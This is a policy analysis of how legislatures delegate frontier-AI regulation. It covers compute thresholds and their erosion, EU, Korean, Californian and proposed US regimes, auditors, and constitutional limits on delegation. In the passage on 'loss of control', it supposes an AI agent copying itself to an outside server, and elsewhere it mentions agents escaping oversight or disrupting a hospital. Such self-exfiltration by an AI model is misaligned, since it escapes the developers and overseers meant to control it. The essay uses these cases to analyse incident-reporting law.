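| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Giving a regulator limited power works better than fixing a rule in the statute until the gap between the regulator's goal and the legislature's is as large as the worst possible shock. Legislators who distrust a regulator can therefore often do better by limiting its power than by writing every detail themselves.

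The evidence broadly fits the model. Epstein and O'Halloran examined more than 250 major American laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave agencies less discretion when the other party held the White House. Huber and Shipan used a statute's length to measure how much it fixed. They found that American state legislatures wrote longer laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, when they disagreed with the governor and had the resources to write in detail.

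Congress will be in that position from January, when Democratic majorities will face a Republican administration. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, with its extra duties for developers, is consistent with the prediction, though she may simply want a stronger bill.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the legislature knows who will use the power. Suppose today's regulator is 1 away from the legislature, but there is an even chance that the next government's regulator will be 3 away. The average loss from delegating is then (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, more than the fixed rule's 3.

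In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Congress had set no threshold of its own, so the reporting requirement ended without a vote.

A regulator's goals can also change without an election. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often come to control the agencies that regulate them. This is likely to happen in frontier AI because a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge and employ many of the people who could check it.

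The regulator in the model also knows the shock exactly. If its estimate were off by 1, equally often too high or too low, the loss from delegation would be a² + 1. For a regulator 1.5 away, the loss would then be 3.25 instead of 2.25, and the fixed rule would be better. Days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the EU's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. EU lawmakers had just added a requirement to the act that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model developers, have adequate resources. But the requirement is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no money.

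Regulators usually have to get their information from the companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, which takes skilled staff.

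The model also omits two things that matter for a computing threshold. Its legislature acts only once, whereas a real one can amend a fixed rule, so the rule does less harm if amendments come quickly. The model also leaves out the value of predictability. A developer planning a training run that will last months needs to know whether the law will apply, which is harder to predict if a regulator keeps adjusting the threshold.

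### How a computing threshold ages

Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, and a law takes effect with a threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer could match the models that legislators had in mind with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations after one year and about 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Both figures are below the threshold, so the law would not cover the developer's model in either year.

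A threefold yearly fall is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), much of whose team worked at the research group Epoch AI. The study compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 by how well they predicted text and how much computing their training took. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

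Other estimates fall within or near that range. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that image classifiers improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year from 2012 to 2019. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had risen to about 4. His figure is not a measurement, but he could see unpublished results.

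| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | What took 10^25 operations takes, two years later | Time until what took 10^26 takes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
| 1.8 times | Language models, slow end | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 times | Language models, central estimate | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
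| 5.3 times | Language models, fast end | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

The spread is wide enough to change the policy. At the slow end, a legislature that revisited the threshold every four years would find it wrong by a factor of about ten. At the fast end, the threshold would be that far off in less than a year and a half.

A single rate may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the famous improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the measured gain. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. An improvement measured at one scale may therefore not carry over to another. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply, for example by letting it use tools.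 *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that most such techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing.

A second trend has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading models was growing four to five times a year, so a threshold that at first covers only the leaders soon covers many others. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that "tens of models" would pass the EU's threshold within months.

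The two trends call for opposite corrections. The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, but rise as leading developers use more computing power if it is meant to cover only the most capable models of the day. Better chips also let smaller companies reach the threshold by making each operation cheaper, though they don't change how many operations a capability takes.

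Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler responded to such concerns in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that computing is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training and a regulator can check it. They argue that passing the threshold should lead to closer examination, and that the findings should determine the precautions. This makes an outdated threshold less harmful, provided that regulators can also examine models below it.

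### Who can change the number

The EU AI Act comes closest to using the threshold as a filter. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to qualify, and its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so it can cover a dangerous model without changing the threshold.

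The Commission must also amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Under Chapter XI of the EU AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

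The Commission had not used this power by April 2026. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Parliament and the Council could have changed the number in July, when they amended many other articles of the act, but they left Article 51 unchanged. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has defended the act's ability to keep up with AI by pointing to the advice of the 60-member scientific panel, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The Commission has the powers it needs to keep up, but the threshold shows that it may not use them.

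South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, leaves its training-compute threshold to a presidential decree. Developers who pass the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry drafted the decree, and the cabinet approved it in the act's first year. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations and limited the duties to systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

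The ministry said that no Korean model met the test when the act took effect, so the safety duty that the National Assembly had passed applied to no domestic developer. The government could lower the threshold quickly, since amending a decree normally requires a public notice of about 40 days and a cabinet decision. An Assembly committee can review a decree and send the ministry its opinion, but it can't veto the decree. To overrule the government, the Assembly would have to amend the act.

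California's legislature kept control of its threshold and asked only for yearly advice, first due by 1 January 2027. Acting on a recommendation would require a bill, which usually takes most of a year to pass and takes effect the following January. By then, according to the central estimate above, what took 10^26 operations at the time of the advice would take about 3.5 × 10^25. Any amending bill would also let developers and safety groups try to reopen the rest of the law, so legislators may prefer to leave an outdated number in place.

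The June draft of the Great American AI Act combined the two approaches. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the head of the federal AI standards center would have sent Congress yearly recommendations on the definitions starting in 2028, and the Secretary of Commerce would have written rules on which model changes were large enough to matter. New York's RAISE Act also lets regulators make rules.

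The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision. The ordinary procedure for federal rules would apply, so the Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final version.

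Congress could overturn such a rule through the faster procedure in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but the president would have to sign the resolution or Congress would have to override a veto. Constitutions and courts also set limits.

The one-way restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could not lower it.

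In the model's terms, Congress would be limiting a regulator that might turn out stricter than Congress wants. At present, a regulator that is too lenient seems the greater danger. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the president opposes binding AI regulation. A regulator who wanted weaker oversight could raise the threshold until it covered few companies. Opponents could sue, arguing that the new threshold no longer covered the dangerous models, but they would have to persuade judges to overrule an agency on a technical question.

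| Law | Who decides the number | How fast | Check by the legislature | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Three to six months after the Commission adopts a change | Parliament or Council can object, or revoke the power | Still 10^25 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President and cabinet, by decree | A few months | A committee can comment | 10^26, with two further tests |
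| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | About a year | It makes the decision itself | Still 10^26; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary, who may only raise it | A public rulemaking, then at least 180 days | Congress can overturn the rule if the president agrees | Nothing; the bill hasn't passed |

The American timetable may be the least realistic. The sponsors gave the Under Secretary 180 days for each of the three main sets of rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, and the fastest took one year. Agencies often miss statutory deadlines, and this agency would also have to hire its staff first.

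### Codes of practice

The threshold determines who has duties. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail of those duties. The act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it gives few details. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious security breach and within ten days of a death. California's legislature instead wrote its reporting deadlines into the statute.

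The Commission chose independent experts to write the code, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). They consulted nearly a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The act had called for the code by 2 May 2025, but it appeared on 10 July. That was three weeks before the model rules took effect (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission promised a "reduced administrative burden" to companies that followed the code.

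Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the act, but they have to use other means to show the Commission how they do so.

Following the code doesn't prove compliance. EU product laws often presume that a company complies if it follows an official technical standard, so authorities must show that something is wrong. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that codes of practice give no such presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally. Under the original act, that approval could have given a code general validity across the EU, and a committee of national governments would have had a say in it. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers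 the duties in the act, taking into account the opinion of a board of national representatives, and publish the result.

As a result, the EU checks some small decisions more closely than large ones. Parliament can block a Commission change to the 10^25 threshold, but it has no vote on the code, which sets reporting deadlines and describes how companies should judge whether a model is safe to release. Defenders of this arrangement correctly note that the code is legally voluntary and can't add to the act's duties. However, a company that rejects the code must persuade the Commission that its own approach is as good, and most large developers have chosen to sign.

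One advantage over regulations is that experts can revise codes without waiting for a legislature or a formal rulemaking. Codes also leave a company free to try a better method. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission can still impose common rules for the model duties through an implementing act, a type of delegated legislation that national governments supervise through a committee.

The FRONTIER Act would delegate to private bodies more formally. The statute sets the test, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, but each independent verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods for applying that test in its license application. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if new technology made those methods obsolete, or if models the organization had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had warned of the problem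 and the developer had failed to act. Each step of delegation adds another body whose goals may differ from those of Congress. Revocation is meant to bring the organizations' goals closer to those of Congress, but it mostly works after something has gone wrong.

### The case against skeleton provisions

Two House of Lords committees published the best-known criticisms of broad delegation on the same day in November 2021. *Democracy Denied?*, from the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, and *Government by Diktat*, from the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, both argued that British governments had come to use skeleton provisions and Henry VIII powers routinely, when they should be exceptional.

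Their main objection is that members can't amend a regulation as they can a bill. Rejecting one means losing all of it, so they almost never do. The House of Commons last rejected a regulation in 1979, an order on paraffin prices that the government had put forward by mistake.

Members voting on a skeleton bill also don't know what they are approving, and sometimes ministers don't either. In 2018 the Delegated Powers Committee complained that Parliament couldn't debate a new system of farm payments because the Agriculture Bill didn't contain even an outline of it. According to the 2021 reports, the real rules may also end up in guidance, which Parliament may never see. Members who grant a power because they trust today's government are also giving it to later governments.

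Henry VIII powers attract particular suspicion because they let ministers change laws that Parliament has already passed. The name comes from a 1539 statute that gave the king's proclamations the force of law.

Governments reply that some subjects change too quickly for Acts of Parliament to keep up. A session has room for only a few dozen government bills, and a department whose bill is left out may wait years for another chance. Regulations also let ministers consult the people who will have to follow the rules and correct mistakes without a new Act. This argument is especially strong for AI, because a law passed in 2022 with detailed rules on chatbots would have described products that hardly anyone used a year later.

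The reply supports delegating details that change, and the Lords committees accepted that ministers need some powers of this kind. But legislators can decide the law's purpose, whom it covers and their broad duties without knowing which model will come next, so the reply doesn't justify leaving these out of the statute. Canada left "high-impact" systems undefined, and much of the British clause on AI agents also leaves out matters that legislators should have decided.

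The delegation model leads to a similar conclusion. High uncertainty (a large R) is a good reason to delegate. But that result depends on the legislature knowing the regulator's goals, and a skeleton provision gives power to future ministers whose goals the legislature may not know. Limits written into the statute reduce that risk. The Commission's power over the EU threshold is in effect a Henry VIII power, because the Commission can change the text of the act. But it covers only a few criteria for a stated purpose, and Parliament can revoke it, so it is much easier to defend than an ordinary regulation-making power with no policy content.

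Britain could add stronger checks without giving up speed. Under the super-affirmative procedure, which some Acts already use, ministers publish a draft and must consider comments from parliamentary committees before asking both Houses to approve a final version. Members still can't amend the regulation, but they can persuade ministers to change it before the vote. A sunset clause on the power itself would make ministers return to Parliament and show how they had used it.

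### How delegation changes a bundle

Delegation can help a bundle pass because legislators can leave their disagreements to a regulator. Suppose a bill needs the votes of a safety bloc and an industry bloc, which disagree about how strict its audits should be. A bill with strict audits is worth +2 to the safety bloc and −2 to the industry bloc. A bill with light audits is worth −1 to the safety bloc, because it also blocks state laws, and +1 to the industry bloc. Whichever version the bill contains, one bloc will vote no.

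Now suppose the bill lets a regulator decide how strict the audits will be. If the safety bloc thinks strict audits are 70% likely, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = +1.1. If the industry bloc thinks light audits are 70% likely, it expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1. Both vote yes, though their estimates can't both be right. If both thought the chances were even, the industry bloc would expect −0.5 and the bill would fail.

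The EU's December 2023 deal worked partly in this way, because the negotiators didn't settle what it meant to assess and reduce a systemic risk. Companies, academics and civil society groups then argued over that for months while the experts drafted the code. Postponing a dispute doesn't always win votes, though. In Canada, undefined terms made the AI act harder to defend, because critics had no reason to expect the regulations would suit them.

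Delegation can also make one part of a law depend on rules made under another part. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. If the Under Secretary's minimum requirements came out on time, developers would have about six months to adjust to them. If the requirements came out more than six months late, the duty to publish would begin without them. The duty could still work, because the bill itself lists nine subjects that every framework must cover.

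Independent verification could not start in the same way, because very large developers would have to hire a licensed organization, and nobody could get a license until the Under Secretary had written the licensing rules. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay it by not writing those rules, although someone might persuade a court to enforce the deadline.

Meanwhile, the rest of the bundle would take effect. Rep. Trahan's office calls the Under Secretary's powers "narrow", and each is narrow on its own. But the threshold that the Under Secretary can raise also determines who must report incidents, who must publish frameworks and which models an emergency order can reach. Raising it would free some developers from all of these duties at once. Whether states could then regulate those developers would depend on whether courts read "frontier AI" in the preemption clause as covering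 only models above the new threshold. Industry could keep the benefits it gained in the bargain after the safety duties had shrunk, without another vote in Congress.

Sponsors can guard against this by making one part of the statute depend on another. For example, a preemption clause could take effect only when the federal rules were in force, or lapse for any developer that a higher threshold removed from coverage. Such conditions protect the bargain but make the clause's dates uncertain. European lawmakers chose fixed dates when late technical standards forced them to postpone the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that they didn't tie the new dates to the publication of the standards. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them unless lawmakers amend the act again.

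## What limits do constitutions and courts put on that delegation?

American judges let Congress delegate a great deal if it states a policy and sets boundaries, but they expect the statute to grant any very large power clearly. EU law reserves the main political choices for the legislature. In Britain, Parliament can give ministers as much lawmaking power as it likes, and the courts can only check that ministers stay within it.

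### How much guidance Congress must give

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court has inferred that Congress can't give that power away, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. But since 1928 the Court has let Congress leave the details of a law to an agency if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Judges check whether the law states the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. They expect more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one.

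Congress nearly always passes this test. The Court has struck down grants of power to the executive for lack of guidance in only two cases, both in 1935. Opponents of federal regulation hoped the Court would tighten the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect enough money from phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools and libraries, but set no rate or cap. For early 2022 the FCC charged companies 25.2% of their revenue subject to the charge. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that a law that raises money needs a numerical limit.

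The justices disagreed, six to three. The FCC had to collect an amount "sufficient" for the program and no more, and the program could pay only for services that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion noted that a cap of $5 trillion would have satisfied the challengers without limiting anything. It also accepted that the FCC could change which services it subsidized as technology changed. If the statute had specified a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago.

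That reasoning helps the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary of Commerce to write minimum requirements for assessments by licensed private auditors. The general policy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets boundaries by defining catastrophic risk and by requiring only very large developers to have an auditor. In 2001 the Court accepted a vaguer instruction, to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health".

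The weak point is the word "benefits", which the bill doesn't define. One Under Secretary might count only medical and scientific advances, while another might add company profits or military advantage. Current law probably allows this much discretion. But three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and a short list of the benefits that count would protect the provision if a later majority required more guidance from Congress.

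### When private auditors make the judgment

Consumers' Research also objected that the FCC relied on a private nonprofit company to estimate the fund's costs. Two coal cases show the limits on such private involvement. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law that had boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

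The fund was constitutional because the company's estimates had no effect until the FCC approved them. The challengers replied that the FCC approved them almost automatically. The Supreme Court held that how often the FCC disagreed didn't matter as long as it made the final decision.

The FRONTIER Act's auditors would mainly give advice. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer protects its model weights badly and recommends tighter access. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it will do, and the auditor then has 7 days to give an opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that skips these steps, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. If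 the auditor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can order a halt.

The licensing scheme is probably constitutional because the auditors advise and the government gives the orders. That also makes it weaker than it looks, since a developer could publish a damning report, refuse to act on it and keep operating until the danger became imminent.

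To make the auditors' advice binding, sponsors would need to add a step to the July bill in which the Under Secretary approves, rejects or changes a recommendation before it takes effect. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an auditor's findings, but that produces another private report, not a government decision. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" without specifying who must act. If the Under Secretary used that phrase to make auditors' advice compulsory, developers would have a good argument against the rule based on the 1936 case.

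Horse racing shows how much such a step can matter. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport. A federal appeals court struck down the scheme in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Within weeks Congress gave the commission that power, and in 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking arrangement. The court still objected that the authority could investigate and punish people without enough supervision, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The FRONTIER Act's auditors could demand records but would have to leave lawsuits to federal and state attorneys general.

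In the FCC case, the appeals court had ruled that a broad delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company violated the Constitution together, even if neither did so alone. The justices rejected this reasoning because the two limits on delegation guard against different things, agencies making laws and private parties governing. If they had accepted it, each delegation that sponsors added to a long bill might have endangered the others.

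### Who decides what a word means

A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, suggests that the Court could leave the old test alone because it had already found other ways to restrain agencies, such as no longer deferring to their readings of unclear statutes.

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it dates from the statute's passage and hasn't changed since, but they don't have to follow it.

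The ruling still lets Congress deliberately give an agency discretion. Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its powers and given sound reasons. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation.

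The FRONTIER Act does this in some places and not in others.

| Question | What the bill provides | Who would have the main say |
|---|---|---|
| What must an assessment include? | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements | Under Secretary |
| When does an auditor have a conflict of interest? | The Under Secretary defines this by regulation | Under Secretary |
| Is an applicant's plan "adequate"? | The Under Secretary must make a finding before granting a license | Under Secretary, within the bill's test of benefits and risks |
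| Has a developer lost control of a model? | The bill uses the phrase "loss of control" but neither defines it nor expressly lets anyone else do so | Courts |

Auditing is thus fairly safe from *Loper Bright*, but incident reporting is less so. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy ten minutes later. The developer doesn't report it because it doesn't consider this a loss of control, but the Under Secretary has published guidance saying that such an event is one. If the attorney general sued, a judge would decide what "loss of control" meant, perhaps years after the incident. Adding the words "as defined by regulations of the Under Secretary" to the statute would give the agency's definition much more weight.

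Sponsors might still leave the phrase "loss of control" as it is. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could often replace its predecessor's reading of a statute with another permissible one. Now a court's reading generally stays in place until Congress changes the statute. Under a president who opposes binding AI rules, safety advocates may prefer to have judges define the phrase rather than an official who could define it narrowly.

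An explicit grant also has to cite the correct provision. The clause that lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. They evidently had letters in an earlier draft, since the twelfth definition is "frontier model" and *l* is the twelfth letter. A court would probably understand what the sponsors meant, but the error is easy to correct before it leads to a lawsuit.

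### Powers too large to infer

Judges are most suspicious when an agency claims a huge power based on vague statutory language. Under the major questions doctrine, the government must then show that Congress clearly authorized that power. The U.S. Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a national shift away from coal power, and in 2023 to stop the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

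The issue returned in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 emergency law lets the president "regulate" imports to deal with foreign threats, and President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February, six justices ruled that it gave him no power to impose tariffs. Three of them, including Chief Justice John Roberts, relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three, including Kagan, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The ruling therefore didn't extend the doctrine as binding precedent, but it still shows how a vague grant of power can fail in court.

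Roberts contrasted the 1977 law with statutes that do let presidents impose tariffs. Those statutes use words such as "duty", limit the rate or the duration, and usually require an investigation first. One allows a surcharge of at most 15% for 150 days. He also rejected the argument that judges should read emergency laws more generously, reasoning that emergencies give presidents an excuse to take power from Congress.

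The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders follow the safer pattern because the bill names the power, defines when the Secretary may use it and limits how long an order lasts. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president couldn't use the 1977 law or another general statute for that purpose, and a developer could sue if the president tried.

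Licensing would be more vulnerable in court if an Under Secretary read the power too broadly. The bill allows "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the licensing scheme. If the Under Secretary relied on those words to ban the release of any new model until an auditor had approved it, a court would probably strike the rule down, because it would turn a scheme for licensing auditors into one for approving AI models. The bill requires very large developers to undergo continuing assessment but doesn't make release depend on the result. If Congress wants approval before release, it will have to write that into the statute.

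The standards for auditors raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The Under Secretary could safely require auditors to test a model's cyberattack capabilities, because cyberattacks are one of the catastrophic risks in the bill. Requiring them to assess a model's effect on jobs or elections would go beyond the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, even if those are reasonable subjects for an audit.

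### The European Union: essential elements

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature authorize the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The legislature must decide the essential elements itself and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates.

The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10). In 2010 the Council used a power to supplement the EU's border code to adopt rules for patrols at sea, which let guards stop and search ships, detain people on board and take them to another country. The Court of Justice annulled the rules in 2012. It held that essential elements involve political choices in which the legislature must weigh conflicting interests, and that powers which interfere so seriously with people's fundamental rights need the legislature's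 involvement. Judges decide what is essential on objective grounds, so the legislature can't avoid the rule by calling something a detail. The case arose under an older procedure, but the same idea applies under Article 290.

The Commission can also break the rule by contradicting a choice the legislature has made. EU lawmakers had required energy labels to show how much power an appliance consumes during use. The Commission's labels for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with empty dust containers, although a cleaner may use more power as its container fills. Dyson, a manufacturer, challenged the labelling rules, and the EU's General Court annulled them in 2018.

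The EU AI Act's delegated powers seem to fit within these limits. Parliament and the Council decided that models with systemic risk should have extra duties, what those duties are and how large the fines can be. The Commission can change the computing threshold, but the test of whether a model has "high impact capabilities" stays in the act. If the Commission set a threshold that had little to do with capabilities, a developer could make Dyson's argument. The Commission could not use the same power to require a license for every new model, because that would be a new political choice.

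The act sets a similar limit for high-risk uses of AI. As adopted in 2024, it lists eight areas, such as employment and education. The Commission can add a use within one of these areas if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but only the legislature can add a new area.

### The European Union: agencies and private bodies

EU law is stricter than American law about delegating power to other bodies. *Meroni* (1958) resembles the FCC case. Steelmakers had to pay into a fund that subsidized imported scrap metal, which two private companies in Brussels managed. An Italian steel company challenged its bill. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, could delegate only clearly defined executive tasks and had to supervise them. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because whoever used it would in effect be making policy.

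The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12). The case concerned short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The legislature had let the EU's securities agency ban the practice in an emergency. Britain argued that this broke the *Meroni* rule, but the Court upheld the power. The agency could act only if a threat to markets crossed borders and national authorities hadn't dealt with it. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. The agency was also a public body that the legislature had set up, unlike the companies in *Meroni*.

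The AI Act mostly avoids the problem by leaving decisions with the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission's power does not pass to a separate body. The scientific panel can warn about a model, and outside experts can evaluate one on the Commission's behalf, but neither can give developers orders.

An auditor of the American kind would fit less easily if its findings bound developers. Weighing all of a model's benefits against the chance of a catastrophe requires the kind of wide judgment that the Court refused in 1958 to let private companies exercise. Private firms already certify medical devices for sale in the EU, but national authorities choose and monitor those firms, which check products against detailed requirements in legislation. No such requirements yet exist for deciding whether a frontier model's precautions are adequate.

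### The United Kingdom: what the words allow

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much. They can quash regulations that go beyond the power in the Act or, in most cases, that breach the Human Rights Act. When the meaning of a Henry VIII power is in doubt, they tend to read it narrowly.

Courts can quash regulations that go beyond what an Act allows, as they did in a recent case about protests. Police in England and Wales can restrict protests that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community", and in 2022 Parliament let the home secretary define that phrase by regulations. In 2023 Suella Braverman, then home secretary, defined it to cover any disruption that was "more than minor". The House of Lords had rejected similar wording in a bill a few months earlier, but both Houses approved the regulations. Liberty, a civil liberties group, sued.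 The High Court quashed the definition in 2024 because "serious" can't mean "more than minor", and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025.

Parliament's approval therefore doesn't protect regulations that go beyond the Act. In the cyber security bill, the clause on AI agents concerns incidents involving a "loss of oversight or control", and that wording would set the limit. If ministers used the clause to make developers test whether every model could help with biological weapons, a court would probably quash the regulations. Requiring a developer to hand over its records after an agent disrupted a hospital would be much harder to challenge.

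Courts have fewer limits to enforce when Parliament delegates power in broader terms. Under a skeleton provision on "the safety of frontier models", almost any rule ministers chose would fall within the power. Supervision would then depend on parliamentary committees, which can only advise, and approval votes, which the government nearly always wins.

### The same clause in three systems

The differences are easiest to see by imagining that legislators in each system pass the same three clauses. The answers are estimates, because a court would also consider the rest of the statute.

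| Clause | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The regulator may make rules about the safety of frontier models" | Might survive, but courts would probably not read it to allow a ban on releases | Invalid, because the legislature has left out the essential elements | Valid |
| "Developers must carry out whatever a licensed private auditor recommends" | Probably invalid unless an agency can review the recommendations | Probably invalid without precise criteria and public supervision | Valid |
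| "The regulator may change the computing threshold to reflect better algorithms and chips" | Valid | Valid, if the law also limits the power's scope and duration | Valid |

Legislators in all of these systems can let a regulator set a computing threshold. The EU and US limits apply mainly to decisions about who has power over developers and what developers can be required to do.

None of these limits directly penalizes a bill for covering many subjects. Their indirect effect is greater, because they restrict how many disagreements a coalition can leave to a regulator. EU negotiators could postpone the question of how to assess a systemic risk, but they had to decide for themselves whether powerful models should have binding duties. A broad bill contains more choices of this kind, so Article 290 makes it slower to negotiate, though the AI Act still passed.

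American law has a similar but milder effect. Congress can leave more to regulators than EU legislators can, but it needs to grant each major power clearly, with limits and reasons. A bill that deals only with frontier models can do this in a few dozen pages. A bill that also regulates hiring software, chatbots and copyright would need to do it in every part, and the added detail would give more groups something to oppose.

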